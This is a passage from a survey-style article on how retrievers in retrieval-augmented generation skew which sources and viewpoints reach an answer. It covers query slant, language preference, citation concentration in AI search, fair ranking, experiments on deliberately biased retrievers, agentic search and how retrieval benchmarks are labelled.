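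One reason for the failures is that a dense retriever turns a query into a single embedding, which cannot be close to two distant groups of documents at once. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) tested four retrievers on factual questions with several correct answers. All four did worse when the documents holding those answers lay further apart. A model that produced several embeddings per query scored 4% and 21% higher than a single-embedding version on two datasets. A single query embedding may therefore miss one of two opposed views when they lie far apart, while MMR may treat them as repetition when they lie close together.

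### Results that follow the question's slant

When the retrievers in Chen and Choi's tests returned passages from only one side of a question, it was usually the side that answers "yes". For "does raising the minimum wage cost jobs", that would be a study finding job losses. The retrievers also returned more passages in favour of a view when the query stated that view.

*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in political news. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same angle on a news story. For a proposed federal minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning query is about how it would benefit low-income workers despite some job losses, and the right-leaning one is about how it would hurt employment and small businesses. The retrieval collection had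 equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story.

The researchers scored each set of ten results by its lean:

lean(q) = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

All six retrievers, including BM25, returned results that leaned further right for the right-leaning queries. The average gap between the two versions of each query ranged from 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one such swap in every four to nine pairs of queries. This effect is small for any one reader. It persisted when the researchers controlled for differences in vocabulary, so the retrievers were not just matching partisan words. Some of the gap may also reflect what the user wanted, because a person who asks about costs has a reason to read about them.

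### The language of the question

In a multilingual collection, a retriever's preference between languages can decide which country's sources an assistant reads. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of this preference. It gave 33 retrievers collections in which the same passage appeared in several languages. In one set, with 12 languages, a retriever with no preference would score the query-language version highest for about 8% of queries. The actual figures ranged from 23% to 99.9%, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 76% and the larger of Jina's two v5 models at 65%.

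A retriever's preference for passages in the query's language can help users. Jang and colleagues found that a small language model answered non-English questions less accurately, and less often in the user's language, when it was given the right passage in English than when it was given the same passage in the question's language. But retrievers that were better at finding the right content tended to have a weaker preference for the query's language. A developer who picks the retriever with the highest benchmark score may therefore get more results that users cannot read.

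The earlier paper *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) reported that retrievers strongly favour both the query's language and languages with a lot of text online, such as English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that much of the apparent preference for English arises because most of the evidence is in English. In the questions they used, 73% of the passages known to contain answers were in English. After adjusting statistically for this and other imbalances, they conclude that retrievers fundamentally prefer the query's own language.

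Their adjusted scores only partly support that conclusion. The query's language came first for four of the eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese). English still came first for French, Italian and Spanish queries, and Japanese narrowly came first for Korean ones. Together with Jang and colleagues' results, this suggests that most retrievers favour the query's language when equivalent text exists in it. Often no such text exists, and they return English sources instead.

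Either tendency matters more when sources in different languages disagree. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) introduced a test set of 720 queries about 251 disputed territories, with retrieved Wikipedia passages labelled by the side they support. For Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa that Morocco claims, the passages come from the Arabic, Spanish and English editions. A retriever that strongly favours the query's language could give Arabic and Spanish speakers different evidence about who owns the city, while one that favours English could give both groups an outsider's account.

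*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) ran a more extreme version of this test with articles from state media. Answers differed most across languages when retrieval for each query was limited to the foreign-targeted state media of the country associated with its language, such as Russian outlets for a query in Russian. Because the researchers imposed this restriction, the result shows how a complete language preference could affect answers but doesn't measure how often retrievers cause such differences.

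The language model can slant an answer independently of the retriever. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) found that models given conflicting documents favoured those in English and in the query's language. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models cited the same content more accurately when the document was in the query's language. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to three recent models in 112 languages, and the models' assessments changed with the language of the question. An audit of a finished multilingual assistant therefore cannot attribute a slanted answer to the retriever without checking which documents were retrieved.

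The variety of a language in which a question is written can also affect retrieval. Tang and colleagues rewrote 4,999 health questions with features of African American Language, a variety of English, and all six retrievers ranked the doctor's original reply lower, with average reciprocal rank falling by 0.023 to 0.051. The rewriting added some errors, which probably inflated the drop, but the researchers also found lower ranks for questions that people had written in this variety themselves.

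### Which sites AI search products cite

AI search products such as ChatGPT and Perplexity show links to some of the pages behind an answer, so outsiders can count their sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six of them and to Google and Bing in mid-2025. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites per answer, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites on the first page of ordinary search results.

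Across all the queries, however, the AI products spread their citations slightly more evenly. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets an equal share and approaches 1 if a few sites get nearly all the citations. All six AI products had a lower index than Google and Bing, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI search. The public as a whole may therefore reach more sources, even though one person asking one question sees fewer than before.

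The AI products also favoured less popular sites, clearly structured pages and readable text. Among news sites, ChatGPT favoured the agencies Reuters and AP, while Google and Bing more often returned CNN, USA Today and the conservative opinion site Townhall. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) summarises earlier audits which found that, for commercial questions, AI search favours independent coverage of a product over the company's own pages, and well-known brands over local ones.

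Other audits found more concentration. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that sources were more concentrated in the AI summaries of Baidu, China's main search engine (Gini index 0.895), than in Google's summaries in Chinese (0.50) or English (0.46). The top website supplied 27% of the sources in Baidu's summaries and about 6% in Google's. Whether AI search narrows or widens the range of sources thus depends on the product, the subject and the country.

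The products also cite mostly different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June 2026 and found that 509 of the 528 cited pages were cited by only one of the four. Within each product, the ten most-cited websites received 29% to 34% of the citations.

### Index, retriever, deals or model

For an answer to cite a page, the search index has to contain the page, the language model has to write a search query that suits it, the retriever has to rank it highly, and the model has to use it. Citation audits cover only the outcome of this process.

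Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's concentration of sources differed significantly from Google's but not from Bing's, and suggest this is because ChatGPT relies on Bing's index. The index cannot explain every difference, because Google Search, Google's AI Mode and Gemini come from one company and still differed in at least 30% of the websites they returned. Zhang and colleagues think this is because AI products split a question into several searches.

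Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, separated two of the stages more directly by changing the user's location across 31,200 answers. In ChatGPT, the language model added the declared city to its searches, and the search system itself also returned local results for queries that named no place. Gemini ignored the declared location and followed the country of the internet connection, and most of its sources changed even for questions unrelated to place.

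Licensing deals could also affect which sources get cited. OpenAI has licensed news from the Associated Press, one of the two agencies that ChatGPT favoured. But agencies also produce the original reports that other outlets republish, which could explain the preference without any deal. Comparing a publisher's share of citations before and after it signs a deal would be a better test. Relevance labels can affect retrieval too, but the companies do not publish enough about their rankers for anyone to trace a citation back to the labels.

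### Sharing exposure among sources

A site that ranks just below the cut-off gets no readers from an assistant, even if its page is as good as the ones above it. Research on fair ranking tries to give equally good documents equal exposure over many requests. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) tested whether this makes a RAG system's answers worse.

A lottery replaced the fixed ranking. Each place in the ranking goes to a document drawn at random from those remaining, with probability proportional to exp(s^α), where s is the retriever's score on a scale from 1 to 2. A higher α favours high scores more strongly. If the job-loss study scores 2.0 and the few-losses study 1.9, the job-loss study ranks ahead in about 52% of draws when α is 1, in 95% when α is 4, and in practically all of them when α is 8.

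Kim and Diaz combined three retrievers with four language models and tested the 12 systems on seven personalisation tasks, such as writing text in a user's style from that user's past articles. They counted a document as useful if it improved the model's output. The table covers the two tasks they report in full. It compares the fixed ranking with spreading exposure slightly and with spreading it almost completely.

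| Task | Slight spreading: systems that did at least as well | Near-random ranking: systems that did significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, using academic papers | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Text generation, using news articles | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Most of the gains from slight spreading were too small to be statistically reliable, so the safer reading is that it did little harm. It may sometimes help by moving a distracting passage out of the top five. However, the test conditions favoured spreading. In the news task, 31% of the documents were useful, so a random replacement had a good chance of being useful too. Random selection would do more damage for a factual question with one good passage among millions. The language models were also small and are now old.

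*Towards FairRAG* (2026) later found a clearer trade-off between fairness and utility. It adapted Kim and Diaz's lottery to give demographic groups fairer exposure, and the groups' representation in the answers closely followed their exposure in the rankings. The version that produced the most equal representation in answers also had the lowest utility of the methods tested. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that adding retrieved documents to prompts that ask for varied answers clearly lowered quality. Its own method, which organises both the search and the writing around different viewpoints, lowered quality less.

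Fair exposure for sources does not guarantee a balanced answer for each reader. If a lottery chooses between two studies and the assistant reads only one passage, half the users might get the study that found job losses and the other half the study that found few. Both research teams would get equal exposure, but each user would see only one side.

### The case against diversity

Journalists use the term false balance for coverage that gives a poorly supported view the same prominence as a well-supported one. A retriever designed for variety can produce it automatically. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. By the measure that Chen and Choi use, five large studies that found no link would fail, because they express only one perspective. Replacing one of them with a page that repeats the discredited claim would give the set a perfect score. The language model's answer might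 still correct the claim, but the retrieved page would make a correct answer harder to produce.

Selecting for diversity can also remove good evidence. In the worked example, B was a news report that added nothing to A. If B had been an independent study that confirmed A's result with new data, its text might have been just as similar to A's, and MMR would then have dropped it too. The reader would see one study on each side and not learn that one of the results had been replicated.

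Someone also has to decide which views to include. *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019), an early paper on retrieving perspectives, calls an exhaustive range impractical and aims for a small, varied set. Even a two-sided account of the minimum wage debate is simplified, since an economist may think small increases eliminate few jobs and large ones eliminate many. One definition of fairness in *WARP* rewards an answer for including rare opinions even if they get disproportionate space. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* argues instead that the retrieved texts should reflect how opinions are distributed. That suits a question about what people think, but a view's popularity is a poor guide to whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

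These objections are good reasons not to apply one diversity setting to every query. They are weaker reasons to keep the ordinary ranking, because it also affects which views are retrieved, partly through the wording of the question and the number of near-copies in the collection. When careful studies conflict, as they do on the minimum wage, an assistant with room for two passages serves its user better with both studies than with one study and a news report about it. When the evidence mostly supports one side, the assistant should use the space for the best evidence. A retriever's similarity scores don't show which of these cases a query falls into. If a developer has a language model sort the queries, the model's output determines which questions are treated as still open.

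## How a retriever's preferences change answers

One-sided passages change an answer only if the language model follows them. The model might instead rely on what it learned in training, which may lean the other way. Kim and colleagues tested how much a retriever's lean affects the answer by training many versions of one retriever to lean in different directions and connecting them to the same language models.

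### Training a retriever to lean

The experiment used questions with acceptable answers on both sides, so that a system could favor one side without making a factual error. Each of the 145 test questions on gender, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", can be answered with a man or a woman. Each of the 200 political test questions offers a choice between a liberal and a conservative answer. On the minimum wage, the liberal answer is that an increase improves low-income workers' standard of living, and the conservative answer is that it leads to job losses and hurts small businesses.

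The researchers gave each set of documents or answers a bias score:

b = (1/|S|) · Σ (b₁(s) − b₂(s))

S is the set of items, and |S| is its size. For each item s, b₁ is 1 if the item favours women or conservative views and 0 otherwise, and b₂ does the same for men or liberal views. The score ranges from −1, when every item favours men or liberal views, to 1, when every item favours women or conservative views. A system that names seven men and three women scores (3 − 7)/10, or −0.4. The same score applies to a retriever's top-ranked documents, a language model's answers without retrieval, and the complete system's answers.

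Kim and colleagues started from GTE-base, a retriever with 109 million parameters, and trained it further with a contrastive loss. They used documents about women or with conservative views as the relevant examples, and documents about men or with liberal views as the negatives. Many of these documents came from MS MARCO and FEVER. Some versions changed only the last few layers, and others blended the new weights with the original ones. This produced 60 retrievers for each set of questions, 120 in all. They picked 20 from each group to cover the full range of bias and connected them to six language models, which made 240 systems. Each system passed only the top-ranked document to its language model.

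This is the only experiment described so far that tested how changing the relevance labels affects the answers. Its labels were far more one-sided than those of any ordinary group of assessors, so it can show that slanted labels lead to slanted answers, but not how much ordinary labels slant them.

### How much of the lean gets through

Kim and colleagues describe the result with a simple equation:

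R = s · E + L + ε

R is the bias of the complete system, E is the bias of the retriever, and L is the bias of the language model without retrieval. The sensitivity s is the share of a change in the retriever's bias that reaches the answers, and ε is the remainder. For all six language models, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the retriever's.

Take the gender questions and Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. With the original retriever, whose bias was −0.25, the system scored −0.64. The system would reach 0 with a retriever bias of 0.32. The slope between these two points is

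s ≈ (0 − (−0.64)) / (0.32 − (−0.25)) = 0.64 / 0.57 ≈ 1.1

so the answers moved slightly further than the documents did. On the same line, a perfectly neutral retriever would leave the system at about −0.36, and it would still name men about 68% of the time. Llama 405B's own bias was −0.57, so the remainder is about +0.21. That is large enough to make the language model's bias, measured alone, a poor guide to what the system will do.

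The next table repeats the calculation for three political cases.

| Language model and questions | Original retriever's bias | System's bias with it | Retriever bias that brings the system to 0 | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, gender | −0.25 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| Llama 405B, political | −0.43 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, political | −0.43 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
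| Gemma 27B, political | −0.43 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |

Each sensitivity is an estimate from two published points, one of them taken from the line the researchers fitted to their 20 retrievers. Gemma's estimate is the least certain because it depends on a change of only 0.02 in the system's bias. Even so, Gemma is clearly less sensitive than Llama 405B, since reversing the retriever's political bias from −0.43 to +0.43 would shift Gemma's answers by less than 0.1 and Llama's by nearly 0.9.

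The wording of the prompts explains some of the high sensitivities. For the political questions, the prompt instructed the model to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT", meaning the retrieved document. The gender prompt had no such instruction, but it required a single name, and a document about a male athlete supplies one. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models also follow the supplied text more closely. A chat assistant instructed to weigh its sources critically might follow them less.

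### A small retriever against a large model

In 11 of the 12 combinations of language model and question set, the retriever had to lean towards women or conservative views before the system's answers balanced. Kim and colleagues call this reverse-biasing, and it let a retriever with 109 million parameters offset the lean of a language model with 405 billion. A neutral retriever therefore does not guarantee neutral answers. No version of the retriever could balance the political answers of Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong lean of its own and a low sensitivity.

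Reverse-biasing the retriever for the gender task barely changed its general performance. On seven BEIR datasets, the original scored 0.526 on nDCG@1, and the balancing versions scored between 0.519 and 0.528. Scores fell further for some of the political versions. The one that balanced Llama 405B scored 0.513, and the one for Llama 8B scored 0.481, a loss of about 9%. A developer who compared only benchmark scores could easily miss a change that reversed which side the system favoured.

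Kim and colleagues drew the document at random from the top three or top eight, with better matches more likely to be chosen, but this barely changed the bias. Most of the top eight documents leaned the same way. Random selection can spread exposure among the top-ranked documents, but it cannot add a viewpoint that is missing from them.

The two-sided categories leave out many real positions. GPT-4o-mini judged which way the documents leaned, and on a test of 100 political documents it agreed with people 60% of the time. That is almost as often as people agreed with one another (64%), but the category itself is not clearly defined. The language models date from 2024 and are at least two generations old. Most RAG systems also supply several passages rather than one.

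### Several passages at once

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the experiment to two, three and five passages. They left the retriever alone and controlled the bias at each place in the ranking directly. For each place, their software drew a passage from one side of the collection with a chosen probability. The equation then has one weight for each place:

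R = Σ wₚ · Eₚ + L + ε

Eₚ is the bias of the passages in place p, and wₚ is how strongly the language model responds to that place. Suppose the weights for two places are 0.5 and 0.2, L and ε are 0, and a conservative passage has a bias of 1 and a liberal one −1. Two conservative passages then give a score of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A conservative passage followed by a liberal one gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the reverse order gives −0.3. An assistant could therefore receive both minimum-wage studies and still lean towards whichever came first.

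Zhao and colleagues found that the pattern of weights varied by model. On political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to the passages at the start of the list, Mistral responded most to those at both ends, and Qwen responded more evenly to all of them. Each position had less influence as the number of passages grew. The equation predicted the bias of new combinations well in 17 of 24 settings. Its worst result was for Gemma on gender questions with five passages, where Gemma often refused to answer.

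The researchers also ran ordinary retrieval, without controlling the bias of each place.

| Language model and questions | No retrieval | One passage | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, political | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | −0.07 | −0.80 | −0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, gender | −0.26 | −0.79 | −0.48 |

On the political questions, the collection was balanced and the retriever leaned only slightly (−0.12), so retrieval moved both models towards the centre. The gender questions asked for a notable person in an occupation, such as a philosopher, from a collection of Wikipedia biographies. About 75% of the biographies described men, but men made up 90% of the retriever's first choices. Some of that difference may come from the mix of occupations in the questions rather than from the retriever. Llama chose men for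 about 54% of the questions without retrieval, 90% with one passage and 83% with five, so the extra passages removed only a small part of the skew.

Retrieval also made models answer questions they would otherwise have refused. Gemma refused 89% of the political questions without retrieval and 15.5% with one passage. A refusal counts as 0 in the bias score, so Gemma's score of −0.10 without retrieval looks nearly neutral, although almost all the answers it gave were liberal.

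This replication strengthens the finding that answers follow the passages, but its political passages were short partisan statements, which are easier to follow than an economic study with qualifications. Its four models were also no newer than those of Kim and colleagues, so neither experiment shows how closely the models of late 2026 follow the slant of the passages they are given.

### Stereotypes in the collection

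Passages can pull answers towards a stereotype in the same way. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested 16 language models on questions that don't include enough information to answer. In one, a man and a woman arrived late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype.

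The collection held 64,142 sentences, each expressing a stereotype or its reverse. When the researchers restricted retrieval to the stereotypes, all 16 models gave more stereotyped answers about gender, and for ten of them the increase was clearly larger than chance would explain. The gender score for OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, rose from 2.1 to 9.7. The score for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 72B rose from −0.5 to 12.2, even though the model had almost no measured bias of its own. The average gender score for five models rose from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. The researchers translated the sentences by machine, which lost some nuance.

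The influence was much weaker when the question itself contained enough information to determine the answer. Two more elaborate forms of RAG, which check the retrieved documents before using them, did not prevent this influence. Zhang and colleagues had more success by summarising the documents in neutral language before the model read them.

The contents of the collection explain these results better than the retriever's learned preferences do. With the full mixture of sentences, BM25 retrieved the smallest share of stereotypes (46%, against 59% for Contriever), yet four of the five models tested gave their most stereotyped answers with BM25. BM25 is not trained on relevance labels, so labels cannot have caused that result.

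Retrieval from ordinary text can even reduce bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama 3 8B five passages per question from Wikipedia or from a general collection of web pages. On their main set of tests, the overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3, and scores fell in nine of ten categories. When the model also reasoned step by step, the overall score rose to between 3.4 and 3.5. The two studies use different tests, so their numbers are not comparable, but their conclusions are compatible. Stereotyped passages make answers more stereotyped, while varied passages on other matters can weaken the effect of a stereotype already in the model.

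### Errors on questions with a right answer

A retriever's preference for one of two acceptable answers is hard to call an error. When a question has one right answer, a retriever can cause a wrong answer by missing the evidence or by returning a misleading passage that resembles it. When sources conflict, it may return passages that support only one side.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of missing evidence with 830 questions whose short answers are very hard to find. An OpenAI model looked for web pages that supported each known answer, and 14 student assessors spent more than 400 hours checking them. The researchers added distracting pages from Google searches to make a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched this collection with BM25, and 93.5% when it was given all the supporting documents.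 Assessors confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the questions it still got wrong, so GPT-4.1 must have misread them or reasoned badly. Most of its errors when searching therefore came from not finding the evidence, though a set of purely supporting documents is also easier to use than a real list of results.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that systems answered correctly only 2.2% of the time without retrieving a document that held the answer.

 

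When the retriever finds no relevant document, the language model may still produce an answer. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searched 13 times for information about a piece of robotics software and found neither of the two relevant documents. The system then wrongly concluded that the developers had abandoned the software.

A misleading near-match can do harm even when the right evidence is present. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, asked language models to answer from a single irrelevant passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it did not contain the answer. They define the distracting effect of passage p for question q as

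DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, a distracting passage might give the birth date of his son Robert. Amiraz and colleagues scored such passages by the chance that a model answers after reading one instead of declining, so a 30% chance of declining gives a score of 0.7. They found that passages with higher scores lowered accuracy more when they appeared beside a passage with the answer.

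Better retrieval makes the remaining mistakes more harmful. Irrelevant passages were more distracting when they ranked higher, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect near the top of the list. A passage that both the retriever and the reranker wrongly score as relevant has a good chance of misleading the language model too. Strong retrievers still return fewer irrelevant passages, so this is not a reason to choose weak ones. In the harsher test by Fayyaz and colleagues, models were much less accurate when given a document with a planted false answer than when given no document.

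Retrieval can create errors as well as correct them. *NoteVQA* (2026) compared one model's answers with and without search on 252 questions about images. Search corrected 33 wrong answers and made 28 right ones wrong, for a net gain of five. The model made about the same number of searches for the answers it corrected as for those it got newly wrong, so more searches were not a sign of a better answer.

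There is less evidence on one-sided retrieval from real disputes. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* found that language models answered questions about disputed territories more consistently and with less geopolitical bias when they received documents in several languages instead of only the language of the question. The sensitivities reported by Kim and colleagues suggest how large the effect could be on political questions. For Llama 405B, switching the top document from one side to the other in a quarter of the questions would switch the answer in roughly a quarter of them. No experiment covered here gave a model one of two conflicting studies, such as the two on the minimum wage, and then measured how the other would have changed its answer.

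### Do repeated searches correct the retriever?

Many assistants now work as agents that read search results, write a new query and search again. The second query might find what the first one missed. But the agent bases it on what the retriever has already returned, so it might also lead back to the same passages.

*BrowseComp-Plus* tests how much the retriever matters to such agents by changing the retriever while keeping the collection and the agent fixed. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents.

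| Agent's language model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

The better retriever helped every agent, and the weaker agents gained more. Repeated searching also made up for much of BM25's weakness. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single query, BM25 found 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results. GPT-5, which also used BM25 but searched about 23 times per question, found 61.7% of them.

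Zhao, Wei and colleagues found a similar narrowing on harder questions that need several kinds of evidence, in fields such as economics and biology. GPT-5-mini wrote an answer after each of three searches, and GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Average grades for ten retrievers ranged from 3.50 to 3.95 after one search and from 4.07 to 4.31 after three, so the gap between the best and worst nearly halved.

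With newer models, the choice of retriever may matter less still. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave agents a carefully tuned BM25 and let them page through up to 1,000 results per search. GPT-5 answered 74.6% of the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions correctly, slightly more than the 73.0% for the earlier system with Qwen3-Embedding-8B under the same grading. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. But Hsu and colleagues changed the agent's tools and the number of results along with BM25's settings, and did not try a dense retriever in the new system. Their result shows that BM25 can be good enough for a strong agent, but the choice of retriever may still matter.

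Other comparisons disagree about how much the choice of retriever matters. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), an agent's accuracy ranged only from 34.6% to 38.0% across six dense retrievers. These retrievers ordered pages that a keyword filter had already selected, which limited their effect on the results. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), changing a programming agent's search tool moved its score by about 0.04, while changing the language model and its set-up moved it from 0.03 to 0.30. The difference is larger for the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch. *AgentIR* (2026) reports 34.0% for it with BM25, and Hsu and colleagues list it at 68.1% with a retriever trained to use the agent's reasoning as well as its query.

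Which retriever works better also depends on the documents and the queries. BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers in *SAGE* (2026), which attributes this partly to longer documents whose answers are not near the beginning. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found BM25 ahead in most of its tests on short passages, and attributes this to a mismatch between the queries that neural models were trained on and the ones that agents write. If that is right, a retriever can serve an agent poorly even if every label it was trained on is correct, because the labels were made for a different kind of query.

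### When searching again makes things worse

Searching more does not reliably make up for poor early results. Zhao, Wei and colleagues read 175 records of an agent at work and found cases in which the retriever kept returning the same group of passages however the agent reworded its query. In one case, 12 searches returned only 28 different documents out of a possible 60, and the agent never reached the two most important parts of the question. In another, all seven searches explored the same half of a two-part question about climate data. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

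*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compares six agents on the same questions. When some agents succeeded on a question and others failed, the successful ones made an average of 14 fewer searches and found far more of the key documents. Agents usually searched for longer because they had not found the evidence.

Some agents react to poor sources. *DeepStress* (2026) deliberately degraded the documents that agents retrieved. When the documents looked untrustworthy, agents based on GPT models more often named a particular website in their next query. This evidence is exploratory and concerns flaws that an agent can see. A careful study that found job losses has no such flaw, so an agent that retrieves it first has little reason to look for a study that found few losses.

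The tests in which agents overcame a weak retriever also had a known answer or a list of required evidence. On a contested question, an agent can find a credible passage, write a well-supported answer and stop without looking for opposing evidence. A developer could instruct it to look for that evidence. The experiments above show that agents that search repeatedly find more of what they are looking for, but did not measure whether they reduce a political lean.

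### Why users seldom notice

Suppose an assistant answers a question about the minimum wage after retrieving a study that found job losses, but not the one that found few. A user who checks the answer against the cited paper will find every sentence supported, but will not learn that the other study exists. To notice the omission, the user would have to know the subject already or search for contrary evidence themselves.

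The number of citations in an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 cited an average of 3.9 documents per answer with BM25 and 4.3 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, although its accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the two retrievers. The smaller Qwen3-32B cited about 1.8 documents with either retriever. With BM25, only 9% of its citations were to documents that assessors had marked as evidence, and it answered 3.5% of the questions correctly.

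A model's stated confidence can also hide missing evidence. Chen and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. For GPT-4.1 with BM25, the typical gap was 69 percentage points. Most of that gap must be overconfidence, since the model answered only about 15% of the questions correctly. The gap for GPT-5 was much smaller, at 13.5 points with BM25 and 9.1 with the better retriever, so the confidence of stronger models was a more reliable warning on questions with a checkable answer. This measure does not apply to contested questions, where a model's confidence in each sentence can be justified even if the answer leaves out half of the evidence.

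A preference that appears only across many answers is even harder for one person to notice. An assistant that names Shakespeare when asked for a famous writer has given a good answer. Kim and colleagues could detect a preference for men only by counting names over 145 questions, and most users never ask enough similar questions to do the same. The developer can detect such a preference more easily, because the retrieval system can record both the passages the model read and those ranked just below the cut-off.

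## What retriever evaluations measure and miss

Users seldom notice when the retrieved passages are one-sided, so developers have to detect this themselves. They usually compare retrievers by their scores on public benchmarks, which consist of documents, test queries and relevance labels. Whoever made the labels therefore influences which retriever scores highest.

### BEIR, MTEB and RTEB

BEIR, a benchmark from 2021, combines existing datasets. Its tasks, listed in MTEB's *Available Benchmarks*, include datasets on finance, COVID-19 and scientific claims, along with Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER. Many developers also train on the last three, so a retriever can raise its score on them by learning their creators' habits, such as the focus on well-known subjects in FEVER.

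The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) followed in 2022 and covers classification, clustering and reranking as well as retrieval (MTEB, 2025). Its catalogue has a column for how each task got its labels. For a Persian version of ArguAna, a set of arguments and counterarguments, the entry is only "derived", so a developer cannot tell from this whose judgment the labels record.

The multilingual version, described in *MMTEB* (2025), saves computing time by keeping only a sample of hard negatives for its retrieval tasks. One of its English benchmarks uses 2% of the original documents and still ranks models in a similar order. This is enough for choosing the best model, but it makes it harder to study which kinds of documents a retriever tends to rank highly, because most of the documents it might have wrongly ranked highly have been removed.

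Hugging Face launched a newer benchmark, RTEB, in October 2025. *Introducing RTEB* (Hugging Face, 2025) argues that public test sets encourage "teaching to the test" because developers train on data that overlaps with them. RTEB therefore began with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones that only MTEB's maintainers can use. The table shows how five of the private sets match queries to documents.

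| Private test set | Query | Document counted as relevant | Who or what made the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| French tax cases | A case's title | The case with that title | The title itself |
| Program code | A programmer's description of a function | That function | The programmer |
| German dialogues | A summary | The dialogue it summarises | The person who wrote the summary |
| Biomedical questions | A question | Its answer | 15 experts, checked by a doctor |
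| Personal and general finance | A question or instruction | Its answer | Existing datasets and GPT-3.5 |

Most of these matches do not record a comparison between documents. Hugging Face values titles as queries because they give clean labels, and each title does belong to one case. But if the minimum-wage studies were labelled this way, the query would be "The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs" and the correct result would be the paper of that name. A high score would not show which study the retriever ranks first when somebody asks whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

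Hugging Face also acknowledges that about half of the datasets were originally for question answering, so they may favour keyword matching, as SQuAD does.

### What a private test can and cannot reveal

A private test set can still come from public data. Nvidia (2026) reports that its Nemotron-3-Embed-8B led the multilingual RTEB leaderboard on 16 July 2026, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.785 on 16 public tasks. Nvidia lists MIRACL, FinQA, JaQuAD and APPS among the model's training data, and these datasets also supplied public RTEB tasks. It also lists TAT-QA, the source of one of the private finance sets. The model may not have seen the test questions, but it was trained on similar questions, documents and labels.

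MTEB's rebuilt leaderboard lets users check whether a model was trained on benchmark data, according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*. Hugging Face measures this overlap using what developers disclose. If developers disclose only a model's own training data, the measure would miss labels that reached the model through a teacher model, as some MS MARCO labels reached Jina's retrievers through Qwen3 Embedding.

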